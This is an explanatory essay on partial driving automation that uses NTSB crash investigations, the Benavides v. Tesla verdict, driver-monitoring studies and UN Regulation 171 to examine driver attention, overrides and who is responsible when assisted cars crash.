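At 9:48 pm, a 44-year-old man was driving along Interstate 10 in San Antonio, Texas, on his way home to Houston. His Ford's BlueCruise system was on in hands-free mode, and he was following directions on the car's central screen to a charging station. The car was doing 120 km/h, and the limit was 113. A 1999 Honda CR-V was stopped ahead of it in the centre lane.

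The NTSB never found out why the Honda had stopped. Its driver had a blood alcohol level about four times the Texas standard for presuming impairment, which may have contributed. The road was dry, straight and lit, with a clear view of the Honda for about 400 metres, or 12 seconds at the Ford's speed. At least some of the Honda's rear lights were probably on. Another driver, ahead of the Ford in a car without cruise control, had changed lane quickly to avoid the Honda.

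The Ford's driver monitoring system tracked the driver's gaze with a camera on the steering column. It alerted him twice for looking away from the road, 29 and 8 seconds before the crash. Each alert meant he had looked away continuously for at least five seconds. At the second alert, the Honda was about 267 metres away. Braking at 8 m/s² would have stopped the Ford in 70 metres, so he had nearly six seconds after that alert to start braking.

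But the alert was only about his eyes, and the car had given no sign of detecting the Honda. In the last five seconds he again divided his attention between the screen and the road. The distances here are calculated from the car's speed.

| Seconds before impact | Where he looked | Distance to the Honda at the start |
|---|---|---|
| 5.0 to 3.6 | Screen | 167 m |
| 3.6 to 3.2 | Road | 120 m |
| 3.2 to 1.6 | Screen | 107 m |
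| 1.6 to 1.2 | Road | 53 m |
| 1.2 to 0.2 | Screen | 40 m |
| 0.2 to 0 | Road | 7 m |

He looked at the road for one second out of five, and never for longer than 0.4 seconds at a time. When the first glance began, he had about 1.5 seconds to start braking and still stop in time. In a simulator study of manual driving by Horrey and Wickens, which NTSB cites, people took that long on average to respond to a hazard after looking away briefly, and 2 seconds after looking away for more than 1.6 seconds. If he had braked 2 seconds after that first glance began, he would still have reduced the impact speed from 120 km/h to about 58.

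During these five seconds the monitoring system gave no alert and recorded him as attentive. It treats a driver as distracted only after five continuous seconds of looking away, and a 0.2-second glance at the road restarts the count. A driver could therefore spend most of a journey looking at the screen without triggering an alert.

The car's systems didn't make up for his inattention. To avoid needless braking, Ford designed the ACC so that above 105 km/h it doesn't slow down for vehicles that its sensors have never registered as moving. The owner's manual contained general warnings about ACC's limits but didn't mention this one. Automatic emergency braking was switched on but didn't activate. Ford told NTSB that it wouldn't expect current systems of this kind to reach the confidence level needed to brake for a stationary vehicle in these conditions.

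The Honda's driver died. The Ford's driver, who had minor injuries, told the police, "I saw a black thing, and that's about all." Two weeks later he told Ford that he had definitely been paying attention to the road.

The NTSB determined that the probable cause of the crash was the Ford driver's failure to respond because he was distracted, probably by the navigation display. It attributed the distraction to his overreliance on the automation and disengagement from driving. It found that the inability of the Ford's systems to detect and respond to the Honda also contributed, as did the Honda's position in the lane.

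The evidence that the driver was distracted is very strong, but overreliance on the system is harder to establish because people also stare at navigation screens while driving manually. The NTSB inferred overreliance from the pattern of his glances, the earlier alerts, and his familiarity with the system after more than 11,000 miles in the car. The inference is reasonable, especially alongside the on-road studies, but nobody can know how he would have used the screen that night if he had been steering.

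### Philadelphia, 3 March 2024

The other crash happened at 3:16 a.m. on Interstate 95 in Philadelphia. A Toyota Prius had broken down in the left lane, and the driver of a Hyundai Elantra had stopped behind it to help. The Prius driver was standing beside the Elantra, whose driver was getting out. Roadworks had reduced the speed limit there from 89 km/h to 72.

A 23-year-old woman approached in the left lane at about 116 km/h with BlueCruise in hands-free mode. NTSB estimates her blood alcohol at 0.14 to 0.19 grams per decilitre, around twice Pennsylvania's 0.08 threshold for presuming impairment. A blood test also found THC, the main psychoactive substance in cannabis, though it couldn't show when she had used cannabis.

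Twenty-six seconds before the crash, the monitoring system alerted the driver to look at the road. For the last five seconds, it recorded her eyes as directed at the windscreen and rated her as attentive with high confidence. But a photograph its camera took two seconds before impact suggests otherwise. It shows her facing forward with both eyes open, her forearms on the steering wheel, and her left hand around a dark object that looks like a phone.

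Investigators sat a volunteer in the same position in another Mach-E and had him look at a phone held at the top of the wheel. The system recorded him as looking at the windscreen every time, whether he held the phone upright or sideways. The driver's phone records show no call or text at the moment of the crash, but they wouldn't show her using most apps, and NTSB couldn't examine the phone itself. NTSB concluded that she was probably using her phone.

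The Ford recorded more about its own sensors than the car in San Antonio did:

- Two seconds before impact, the sensors were tracking a moving vehicle 71 metres ahead and to the right. This was probably a Hyundai Genesis that had just swerved round the stopped cars.
- From 1.6 to 0.6 seconds before impact, they registered no vehicle ahead at all.
- At 0.4 seconds, they registered a stationary vehicle 15 metres away, with a confidence of 0 on a scale where emergency braking needs 5.
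- In the last 0.2 seconds, the car requested a collision warning. Nobody knows whether it reached the driver, who couldn't have used it anyway.

The Ford hit the Elantra and pushed it into the Prius. Both men died. The Ford's driver, who had minor injuries, told police that the car was in "auto drive" and going no more than 64 mph (103 km/h).

The shape of the road allowed a clear view of the Elantra from at least 160 metres away, or about five seconds at her speed. Allowing for the braking distance, she had roughly three seconds in which to start braking at 8 m/s². At the speed limit she would have had about 6.7 seconds. The Genesis may have blocked her view for part of this time, but NTSB couldn't work out for how long because the car stored only two seconds of sensor data from before the crash.

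The NTSB concluded that the crash was probably caused by the driver's failure to respond because she was impaired by alcohol, which cannabis may have worsened, and distracted, probably by the phone. It attributed the distraction to her overreliance on and misuse of the automation. Her speed contributed, as did Ford's failure to link BlueCruise properly to its system for keeping to speed limits, which allowed her to drive that fast through roadworks.

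This crash is weaker evidence than the one in San Antonio about whether automation makes sober drivers careless, because a drunk driver doing 116 km/h through roadworks at three in the morning is dangerous in any car. The Genesis driver did notice the stopped cars, but swerved, lost control and hit the barriers on the far side. The two crashes show more clearly that a system can misjudge whether a driver is paying attention. In San Antonio the system counted the driver as attentive while he looked mostly at a screen, and in Philadelphia it did so because a phone happened to be in front of the windscreen. On Volvo's test track, many drivers hit the obstacle even though they were looking at it.

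### Does partial automation change the number of crashes?

A supervisor who gets worse as the machine gets better doesn't make the better machine more dangerous overall. What matters is how many failures get past both of them:

missed failures per hour = failures per hour × share that the driver misses

Poor vigilance alone doesn't show whether partial automation increases deaths, because safety also depends on how often the car makes mistakes and how harmful they are. As an illustration, suppose one car makes five mistakes an hour, and its alert driver misses only one in 1,000. A mistake gets through every 200 hours. Another car makes one mistake in 1,000 hours, and its driver misses 28 per cent, the rate at which Volvo's drivers hit the object. A mistake then gets through about every 3,600 hours. The second car is safer despite its much less vigilant driver, unless its missed mistakes are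 on average about 18 times as harmful. They could be, if the first car mostly drifts in its lane in slow traffic and the second runs into stopped vehicles at 120 km/h.

Crash rates are the more direct evidence. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, compared cars that had partial automation with the same or similar models that had only crash-avoidance features such as automatic emergency braking. The study (Cicchino, 2024) covered Nissan Rogues from model years 2017 to 2019 and BMWs from 2013 to 2017. According to NTSB's summary, the cars with partial automation didn't have lower crash rates once the study adjusted for factors such as headlight quality. IIHS concluded that these systems are mainly a convenience.

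That result doesn't show that partial automation makes driving safer or that it causes crashes. Comparing cars with and without a feature is also a poor way to measure the risk while the feature is on. If drivers used it for a tenth of their driving, and it doubled the risk of a crash during that tenth, the car's overall crash rate would rise by only 10 per cent. If it halved the risk instead, the overall rate would fall by 5 per cent. Either change could be hard to distinguish from the effects of other differences between the cars and their owners. The cars in the study are also old, and better sensors and hands-free driving could have changed the answer since.

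By contrast, the benefits of automatic emergency braking and collision warnings are well established. NTSB cites several studies in which they reduced crashes or made them less severe. So if a car with a full set of driver assistance crashes less than an older model, that doesn't show that ACC and lane centring made it safer.

The crash reports that manufacturers send to the government can't settle the question. Since July 2021, NHTSA has required manufacturers to report certain crashes in which partial automation was on within 30 seconds of the crash. By December 2025 Tesla had reported 2,439, about 85 per cent of the total, and Ford had reported 35. Tesla's cars may well crash more often than other companies' cars with the automation on, but these counts can't show it, because there is no record of how far each company's cars drive with it on.

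The companies also differ greatly in how they find out about crashes. Most of Tesla's reports came from data its cars sent automatically. Ford's data programmes weren't built to detect crashes of this kind. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later, when its staff found the driver's post on an owners' forum, and of the Philadelphia crash after a month, when NTSB investigators rang to ask about it.

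## What does a driver's override show about who is in control?

When a driver overrides ACC, the car can record which pedal moved, when and how far. After a crash, lawyers and investigators use these records as evidence of who was in control. The records are good evidence of what the driver's foot did, but they don't show what the driver expected the car to do next. A driver who was badly wrong about that may have had much less control than the pedal data suggest.

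### Four ways for control to change hands

When ACC brakes for a shadow on an empty motorway, the driver can correct it by pressing the accelerator. This counts as exercising control only if the driver knows that the road is clear and that the accelerator will release the brakes.

If adaptive cruise control brakes for a stopped car in the lane, a driver who presses the accelerator overrides a correct action. A driver who sees the stopped car and accelerates anyway has made a terrible choice but is in control, while one who mistakes the braking for another false alarm causes the same crash without choosing it. To be in control here, the driver has to know why the car is braking, or at least see enough of the road to rule out a good reason.

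An override may also switch off only part of the system. For example, pressing the accelerator can stop ACC from braking while lane centring keeps steering. The driver then has to know which functions are still running and what each can do.

Sometimes adaptive cruise control switches itself off without the driver overriding it. To take control, the driver then has to notice that it has switched off and understand what is happening on the road early enough to respond.

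Working pedals give a driver the causal power that Sterz and colleagues require of a supervisor. But in all four cases the driver also needs knowledge, which a pedal sensor can't record.

A crash in Katy, Texas, shows that pedal data can leave much unresolved about who was in control. On 19 June 2026 a Tesla Model 3 left a residential street and hit a house, killing a woman inside. The NTSB's preliminary *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026) reports that the driver had engaged Full Self-Driving and then overrode it by pressing the accelerator to 100 per cent. The car was travelling at more than 70 mph (113 km/h) when it crashed, and The Next Web's *The driver who crashed a Tesla into a Texas home* gives the speed limit as 30 mph (48 km/h).

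Fortune (2026) takes the finding to suggest that the software was not to blame, which is a reasonable conclusion about the speed. But a driver might fully press the accelerator because he wanted to go faster, mistook it for the brake, or had lost consciousness. This driver told police that he had passed out. According to The Next Web, his phone contained searches for "Tesla FSD not aggressive enough", which fit the first explanation better but don't show what he was doing when the accelerator was pressed. If he was unconscious, he overrode the system without being in control of the car.

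### The crash on Card Sound Road

*Benavides v. Tesla* is a lawsuit about a driver who overrode part of his car's automation and then stopped looking at the road. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S towards a T-junction in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. Autopilot limited its cruise control to 45 mph (72 km/h) on that kind of road, but McGee pressed the accelerator to go at 62 mph (100 km/h).

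The driver dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car ran a stop sign and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck two people standing near it. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, suffered serious injuries. Angulo and the family of Benavides Leon sued Tesla.

The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025) sets out the facts both sides accepted before trial. Tesla (2025) added the detail about McGee's hands in a motion after the trial.

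| Time before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 66 s | A dashboard alert warned that the cruise control would not brake |
| 20 s | From here on, the car continuously detected McGee's hands on the wheel |
| 11 s | A driver watching the road would have had a clear view of the junction |
| 1.65 s | Autopilot aborted and displayed an alert, without giving a cause |

McGee accepted that he could have seen the junction from at least 1,000 feet (305 metres) away. At 100 km/h, the car would have taken about 11 seconds to cover that distance. He needed only about 48 metres to stop with hard braking.

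Both sides agreed that McGee had overridden the speed limit on the cruise control and that the car kept steering. They disagreed about whether pressing the pedal had also switched off the rest of Autopilot's speed control and the automatic emergency braking. The dashboard alert supports Tesla's account of the cruise control, but emergency braking is a separate system.

The car's sensors detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and the Tahoe, but the car did not sound a warning or brake. Tesla says it detected them in "shadow mode", which collects data for developing future features and is not connected to the brakes or steering. A driver could reasonably, but wrongly, have assumed that the car would respond to obstacles it detected.

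In three months, McGee had accumulated 23 Autopilot "strikeouts", which the system imposes when it repeatedly detects that a driver is inattentive. He often responded by pulling over, putting the car in Park and back into Drive, and switching Autopilot on again. He had already received one strikeout and five audible warnings on the drive that ended in the crash.

### Which functions are still on?

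Mode confusion happens when a person thinks a system is in one state but it is in another. It is an obvious risk when one name covers several functions. After an earlier crash near Spring, Texas, NTSB (2021) explained that Autopilot requires both the cruise control and Autosteer, Tesla's lane centring, to be engaged. A driver can have one engaged without the other.

McGee's override left automatic steering, the more noticeable function, running. When the steering wheel follows the road by itself, the driver has constant evidence that the automation is on. The driver can easily forget that the car may no longer brake, especially if the only notice was a visual alert more than a minute earlier. An empty road offers no reminder, because the car wouldn't need to brake there anyway.

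An override can also leave nobody steering. Suppose that turning the wheel in a particular car cancels lane centring but leaves ACC on. The driver swerves round some debris at 108 km/h, then relaxes their grip. ACC holds the car's speed, but the driver and the lane centring have both stopped steering. If the car is pointing one degree away from the direction of the lane, it moves sideways by about half a metre a second. With 0.9 metres between the car and the lane marking, it starts to leave the lane in less than two seconds.

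Pressing the brake usually causes less confusion because the driver can feel the car slowing down and ACC stays on stand-by. But a driver who brakes, looks at the scenery and forgets to reactivate ACC may still expect it to brake for the next queue.

*Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (Herrmann, 2026) defines an intervention as a temporary change to an automated process, after which the automation takes over again. The user can pause the process, take over detailed control for a while, or change a threshold. Herrmann argues that the user should clearly notice whether the automation has resumed, and shouldn't be able to forget to switch it back on.

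Of the two pedals, only the accelerator meets part of this standard, because ACC resumes by itself after the driver uses the accelerator but not after the driver brakes. McGee's case suggests that when an override lasts a minute or more, the driver must remember what it has suspended as well as know when the automation resumes.

### Control or confusion?

Tesla's lawyers argue that McGee was driving the car himself. He chose the speed, kept a hand on the wheel and held the accelerator down. Tesla maintains that "no other car in existence would have stopped" while its driver was pressing the accelerator. McGee also admitted that he understood before the crash that the car wouldn't stop for stop signs and that noticing them was his job. He drove the road every week and had always had to brake for that stop sign himself.

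Benavides Leon's family and Angulo argued that McGee had misunderstood what the car would do. McGee testified that he expected it to avoid crashes and thought that "if there was a parked car, it would stop and not hit it". Their expert, Mary Cummings, attributed the crash to complacency and confusion. In her view, McGee felt that dropping his phone didn't matter much because the car would make up for it.

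Cummings conceded that she had no study showing that the name "Autopilot" confuses people, and that McGee might have been distracted without it. There is some evidence of confusion among other drivers. NHTSA called the name misleading, and a survey that Tesla commissioned in Germany found that 47 of 675 drivers (7 per cent) thought the car could drive itself. Even drivers who know it can't may still expect it to brake for a parked car, which is closer to what McGee described.

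Both sides are partly right. McGee knew that he was setting the speed, but if his testimony is accurate, he didn't know that the car would do nothing about the Tahoe. He testified after the crash, when he had a strong incentive to remember expecting more from the car, although he did tell police at the scene that he had been using cruise control.

Confusion about braking may explain why McGee wasn't afraid of hitting a parked car, but it can't explain why he ignored the stop sign. He passed that sign every week and knew the car wouldn't stop for it. Even if everything else he believed had been true, he was about to enter a junction at 100 km/h without looking.

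Tesla's argument that pressing the accelerator tells the car to go also has a weakness. McGee pressed the pedal because he wanted to travel at 100 km/h, not because he had considered the Tahoe and decided against braking for it. A driver who presses the accelerator after the car starts to brake is rejecting that braking, but McGee was already pressing it. Tesla also treats the car's detection of hands on the wheel as a sign that McGee was in control, but he was reaching for something on the floor.

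Carmakers have a good reason to let the accelerator override automatic braking. Drivers use it to cancel phantom braking, when the car brakes for a hazard that isn't there. Without the override, a car would sometimes stop for a shadow with a lorry close behind. Perhaps a car could treat a new press of the pedal differently from one that has lasted a minute, but this would need testing, because a driver who has been pressing the accelerator for a while may also see the road clearly.

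The car might not have braked even without the override. Tesla maintains that emergency braking systems in 2019 responded only to the rear of a vehicle in the car's own lane, whereas the Tahoe was parked off the road with its side facing the car. The plaintiffs' other expert, Alan Moore, never firmly concluded that the emergency braking should have activated. But the override clearly raised the speed, and a car going 62 mph has nearly twice the kinetic energy of the same car going 45.

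### The verdict and the appeal

In June 2025 Judge Beth Bloom allowed the family and Angulo to go to trial on their claims that Autopilot's design was defective and that Tesla had failed to warn drivers adequately. She dismissed their claims of defective manufacturing and negligent misrepresentation. She held that McGee's admission of unsafe driving did not automatically make him solely responsible, "particularly given McGee's testimony that he expected Autopilot to ..." (quoted in Stempel (2025)).

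On 1 August 2025 the jury put 67 per cent of the responsibility on McGee and 33 per cent on Tesla. It set compensation at $129 million, as reported in The Express Tribune's *Florida jury orders Tesla to pay $243m in 2019 autopilot crash* (2025). Tesla's share of that is about $42.6 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone. McGee wasn't a defendant and had already settled with the plaintiffs, according to Autoblog's *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243 Million Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash*, so he owes nothing under this verdict.

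Tesla asked Bloom to overturn the verdict or order a new trial. She refused in February 2026, holding that the evidence "more than supports" the verdict (Insurance Journal, 2026). Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida, and the appeal was pending in July 2026.

Much of the appeal is about the punitive damages. The Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that Tesla did nothing reprehensible enough to deserve them, and points out that the jury held McGee mainly responsible. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the court to throw out the verdict or at least limit punitive damages to three times Tesla's share of the compensation, which would reduce them from $200 million to about $128 million. They argue that excessive awards discourage useful innovation.

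Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*, which is unsympathetic to the request, points out that the judge sanctioned Tesla in October 2025 for "willful" violations. Tesla had told the plaintiffs it did not have certain data from the crash, which an outside researcher later retrieved. This matters beyond the case because the manufacturer often holds the only detailed record of which functions were on.

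Electrek also maintains that McGee trusted the car because of Tesla's marketing. The evidence for that is weaker. McGee testified that he got his ideas from information on the car and had probably watched videos online, including one of people driving Teslas without using their hands. But the court's order doesn't show that he saw Tesla's best-known advertisement, and he didn't think Elon Musk's statements had influenced his decision to buy the car.

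The 33 per cent is the share of responsibility for the injuries that the jury assigned to Tesla, not Tesla's share of control over the car. A manufacturer can be partly responsible for a crash because it made inattention easier, even if only the driver could have prevented it in the last ten seconds. Other juries may reach different results. In the first trial over a fatal crash linked to Autopilot, the driver had been drinking and the jury found Tesla blameless, according to Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*.

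### Control returned in the last second

Autopilot aborted 1.65 seconds before the impact, and McGee was then formally in charge of everything. At 100 km/h the car was about 46 metres from the Tahoe. If he had taken 1.5 seconds to react and then braked as hard as possible, he would still have hit it at about 95 km/h.

In the sixteen crashes that NHTSA examined during its investigation of Autopilot, the system disengaged on average less than one second before the first impact. A driver who needs 1.5 seconds to react would hit the obstacle before touching the brake. The driver may have been in control at the moment of impact according to the system's status, but had no time to use that control.

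If a car's system switches off just before a crash, the timing alone doesn't show that it was designed to shift the blame, though some people suspect this. The system may switch off late because it only detects at the last moment that it can't handle the situation. A late handover also doesn't remove the crash from official statistics, because NHTSA's reporting rule covers systems that were in use within 30 seconds of the crash.

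A late handover doesn't excuse the driver either. Under partial automation the driver is supposed to watch the road throughout, and McGee had about nine seconds in which he could have seen the junction and still stopped. If he was at fault, it was for what he did before and during those nine seconds. Investigators should ask what the driver could see and do before the handover, and give very little weight to who had formal control after it.

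### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compares the operator of an automated system to a car's crumple zone, which protects the people inside by collapsing in a crash. The operator can become a "moral crumple zone" by taking the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent, which protects the technology and the company behind it.

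One of Elish's examples is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the aircraft's airspeed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots made serious mistakes in handling the aircraft. Elish argues that blaming only the pilots leaves out the role of the automation, which had given them little practice at flying by hand and then returned control to them in the middle of an emergency.

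Partial automation seems likely to produce moral crumple zones, because the manufacturer can name the driver as responsible for everything while leaving them a task that people do badly. An obvious objection is that the driver chose to rely on the system. Nobody made McGee switch on Autopilot, press the accelerator or pick up his phone, and he had repeatedly restarted the system after it locked him out. Someone who ignores that many warnings can't easily claim to be a victim of the design.

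This reply is convincing about McGee, but less so about a driver who has had no warnings and whose car fails silently after months of working well. Choosing to rely on a system makes a driver responsible for the risks they understood or should have understood, but not for a limit the manufacturer never mentioned, like the one on Ford's ACC above 105 km/h.

Elish's idea also has to allow for the driver and the manufacturer both being to blame. NHTSA found that Autopilot combined weak checks on how drivers used it with a high degree of control over the car, a mismatch that encouraged drivers to disengage from driving. Tesla had recorded McGee's strikeouts and hadn't significantly restricted his use of the system. One can accept all this and still think McGee drove recklessly, which is roughly what the *Benavides* jury concluded. In financial terms, the verdict is nearly the reverse of a moral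 crumple zone, since the company has to pay far more than its share of the fault would suggest.

In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) tested whether operators themselves feel responsible, using 274 people who supervised a simulated delivery drone. Each participant watched ten short videos in which the drone got into trouble and an alarm sounded. After ten seconds, the participant had up to seven seconds to choose an action or reject all of them. The screen showed six actions, but a simulated AI system greyed out those it classified as unsafe, leaving six, four, two or one available, depending on the participant's group.

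People with only one available action felt less morally responsible for a crash than those with more. They also felt that they had known less and had less causal influence. But having two actions to choose from produced about the same sense of responsibility as having six. (The paper's abstract states that participants' views of the AI's responsibility didn't differ between groups, while its results report a difference between those with one action and those with six.)

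The participants with one action also made better decisions in the first nine rounds, because the AI always left the right action available. Accuracy did not differ significantly among the other three groups. So people felt more responsible when they had a choice, even though it made them worse at preventing crashes. All participants could reject every action, but they did so in fewer than 2 per cent of decisions, probably because rejecting everything couldn't save the drone.

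In the tenth round, every available action led to a drone crash. Participants answered the questions about responsibility soon afterwards, and those who had been able to choose still felt more responsible. They may have been thinking partly of earlier crashes that they could have prevented. But the result suggests that a person can accept blame for a crash because they had several buttons to press, even if none would have prevented it.

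Drivers differ from these participants in important ways. The drone's alarm signaled when to act, nobody was in danger, and the AI restricted people's choices openly. A driver using ACC has all the usual pedals and often gets no alarm. If the same tendency holds on the road, a driver who regains control a second before impact may sincerely feel responsible for failing to stop the car, and investigators shouldn't treat that feeling as evidence that the driver could have stopped it.

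## Which designs and rules keep the driver supervising?

A driver monitoring system checks for signs that the driver of a partially automated car is paying attention and responds when they are missing, though it can't make the driver pay attention. Regulators increasingly rely on these systems. The UN body that writes vehicle rules now lets cars make more decisions without the driver's approval, provided they keep checking where the driver is looking.

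### How a car checks on its driver

Many cars check for hands on the steering wheel. Some use a torque sensor, which registers slight turns of the wheel by the driver and can therefore miss a resting hand. Others use a capacitive sensor, which responds to touch. A car needs a camera that tracks the head or eyes to find out where the driver is looking, and no car on the market can detect what the driver is thinking about.

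If the car doesn't detect signs of attention, it usually starts with a mild warning and then makes it harder to ignore. *Finding windows of opportunity* (Mueller, Gershon and colleagues, 2024) describes how this worked in a 2020 Tesla Model 3 using Autopilot. First, a blue light flashes on the central screen, with a message to turn the wheel slightly. This silent stage can last about 15 seconds, during which a car travelling at 108 km/h covers 450 metres. A single tone follows, then a double one. If the driver still doesn't respond, the car sounds a continuous tone, slows down and locks the driver out of Autopilot for the rest of the drive.

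Manufacturers start with gentle warnings because a sudden alarm can annoy drivers, or startle them into swerving or braking hard. But a driver looking at a phone won't see a silent message on a screen. The slowdown and the lockout are for drivers who hear the alarms and ignore them, and the slowdown also protects a driver who has fallen ill.

### Drivers learn the timing

Mueller and colleagues followed 14 people who had never used partial automation and gave each of them one of these Teslas for a month. Together they drove about 19,600 km with Autopilot on and received 3,858 alerts, roughly one every 5 km. The alert ended at the silent first stage in 98 per cent of cases.

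Between the first week and the fourth, drivers responded faster to alerts but spent more time looking away from the road and doing other things. The number of alerts per mile that ended at the first stage rose by 26 per cent, while the number that escalated fell by 64 per cent. Mueller and colleagues conclude that drivers had learned how long they could safely ignore the system. A manufacturer that counted only escalated alerts would have thought its drivers were becoming more attentive.

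The torque sensor may have encouraged this. Drivers already had a hand on the wheel at the start of 80 per cent of alerts in the first week, but only 43 per cent by the fourth. A driver who gets a warning while holding the wheel learns that the car requires a nudge, which has little to do with watching the road. David Harkey, the president of IIHS, says in its *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) that drivers learn that "paying attention means nudging the steering wheel every few seconds". In 126 cases, drivers moved the wheel with a knee or some other part of the body.

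Lockouts fell from nine in the first week to one in the last. This is limited evidence that they work, because one driver had 12 of the 16, and the fall may largely reflect that person learning to avoid them. The video showed the driver's hands in nine of the lockouts, and in eight of those the driver was touching the wheel when the warnings began. Some drivers may therefore have been locked out for a light grip rather than inattention. The study also had no comparison group without alerts, so it can't show how much worse people would have behaved without them.

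Another approach is to give drivers something to do. Some systems let the driver steer a little within the lane without switching lane centring off, while others switch it off as soon as the driver turns the wheel. IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* reports that drivers whose cars allow shared steering are more inclined to take an active role. This fits Bainbridge's point about operators who still do part of the work. But it may be because people who like to steer buy such cars.

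### What the safeguard ratings found

IIHS's *First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do* (2024) rated 14 systems. Lexus's Teammate was "acceptable", one General Motors system and one Nissan system were "marginal", and the other 11 were "poor". IIHS's ratings page, *partial automation safeguards*, still listed the same 14 systems in January 2026.

To do well, a system has to warn the driver in two forms, such as a sound and a light, within 10 seconds of the driver disengaging. Before 20 seconds, it has to add a third kind of warning or start slowing the car. By 35 seconds, it has to be slowing the car in any case. A car at 108 km/h travels just over a kilometre in that time. The system should also call for help and stay off for the rest of the drive.

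Engineers also covered the monitoring camera, hid the driver's face and had the driver look down or let go of the wheel. None of the 14 systems detected everything it should have. Seven gave no two-part warning in the first 15 seconds, and three only repeated their warnings in an emergency. IIHS pointed out that at least one system performed well in each group of requirements, so the industry already knew how to fix most of these faults.

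IIHS published the ratings nine days after the BlueCruise crash in Philadelphia. The same model, the Mustang Mach-E, was rated "poor" overall but scored "good" for its attention reminders and "acceptable" for its monitoring. Those two scores are consistent with the crashes. The reminders test measures how soon a car reacts to a driver who stops paying attention and doesn't start again, but the driver in San Antonio kept looking up for a fraction of a second. The driver in Philadelphia was probably holding a phone, and IIHS, using a piece of foam the size of a phone, had found that Ford's systems did not detect when a driver's hands were busy with something else.

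### How long a driver can look away

The most detailed legal limits on inattention are in UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), which took effect on 22 September 2024. (UNECE is the UN Economic Commission for Europe.) It covers Level 2 systems, and 61 parties apply it, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2025), a service that tracks vehicle rules. The original text sets these limits for a driver who looks away at more than 10 km/h and doesn't look back:

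| What the car must do | Latest time after the driver looks away | Distance covered at 108 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the driver to look at the road | 5 s | 150 m |
| Repeat the request more strongly, with sound or vibration | 8 s | 240 m |
| Tell the driver to take control immediately | 13 s | 390 m |
| Begin to bring itself to a safe stop | 18 s | 540 m |

These limits are considerably stricter than IIHS's, but still too slow to rescue a driver when ACC misses a stopped car. In the earlier examples of a car doing 108 km/h, the driver had 1.3 to 5.6 seconds from the first sign that ACC had failed to the last chance to brake. A driver who looked away just as that period began would get the request after five seconds, take perhaps 1.5 seconds to respond, and start braking after 6.5 seconds, which is too late in every example.

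The car would have to warn the driver after 0.9 seconds to catch the failure in the 2.4-second example. A warning that early would also go off during many ordinary glances at the speedometer, and drivers would soon hate it. So monitoring can't do much in the few seconds that matter. It has to help earlier, mainly by discouraging long looks away and stopping the car when the driver is asleep, ill or determined to do something else.

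The regulation also requires the car to prompt drivers to hold the wheel after their hands have been off it for five seconds, or ten if the car can confirm that they are looking where they should. On Volvo's test track, though, holding the wheel made no difference. Checking the driver's eyes also has limits, and UNECE concedes that monitoring can't directly detect a driver whose mind is elsewhere.

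### Short glances and what the investigators want

Under Regulation 171, a driver who has looked away may count as attentive again after looking back for as little as 200 milliseconds, the same length of glance that reset the timer in the San Antonio car. The regulation requires manufacturers to have some strategy for drivers who repeatedly look away for short periods, such as requiring a longer look at the road before the timer resets, but manufacturers decide the details.

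Adding up the driver's short looks away would help only if the count covered a long enough period. If the car had started counting from zero five seconds before the San Antonio crash and warned the driver once these looks totaled two seconds, the warning would have come 2.6 seconds before impact. With a 1.5-second reaction and hard braking, he would still have hit the Honda, at about 82 km/h instead of 120. But he had already been looking away for at least five seconds when the car alerted him eight seconds before impact. A car that included this earlier time in its count could have warned him again five seconds before impact, when he still had time to stop.

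After investigating both BlueCruise crashes, NTSB (2026) sent six new recommendations to the US Transportation Department, NHTSA and Ford on 14 April. It wants NHTSA to require all new Level 2 cars to have monitoring that warns drivers when short glances away from the road add up, and that can tell whether they are looking at the road or at a phone held in front of it. It asks Ford to make the same changes to its new vehicles, to ensure that BlueCruise works only when automatic emergency braking is on, and to limit how far above the speed limit drivers can use it.

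NTSB can't order anyone to comply with its new recommendations, but it asked for replies within 90 days. It judged NHTSA's action acceptable on two older recommendations about driver monitoring and unacceptable on two about crash data. All four are now closed, and the new recommendations replace them.

One of the rejected requests, from 2017, would have required manufacturers to report how many miles their cars travel with the automation on. The new recommendations include better crash recorders and cars that notify the manufacturer of a crash, but not mileage reporting. This seems a serious omission, because a regulator that adopted all six would know much more about each crash but still not know whether the changes had made crashes rarer.

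The recommendations on monitoring also apply only to new vehicles. Existing cars will be on the road for many years, and their warnings won't change unless manufacturers update them voluntarily or the regulator pushes for a recall.

### Sleeping drivers and the 2023 recall

Some drivers trick the monitoring system. Koopman describes people attaching purpose-made devices or improvised objects to the steering wheel so that an inattentive driver passes the torque sensor's check. To get around cameras, they have worn sunglasses to hide their eyes or held a phone above the wheel. Others seem to buy a car with advanced partial automation so that it can drive them home when they are drunk, and may believe that this is safer. A warning to stay alert is unlikely to deter someone who bought the car for that purpose.

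On 10 September 2026, US Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi, a Democrat, wrote to the Transportation Secretary about Tesla drivers who appeared to be asleep. Claims Journal's *House Democrat Urges US Action Over Sleeping Tesla Drivers* (2026) reports that he cited 43 videos found by NBC News, 17 of them from 2026. He asked whether NHTSA had tested Tesla's safeguards with the cabin camera blocked, or with drivers wearing hats or sunglasses.

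The videos suggest that drivers can fall asleep with the system on, but they don't show how often. They also may not show that the monitoring failed. The UN limits allow a car to carry a sleeping driver for 18 seconds before it begins to stop, and the IIHS limits allow 35, so a 15-second clip could come from a car that was about to respond. A clip of several minutes would be much stronger evidence of a failure.

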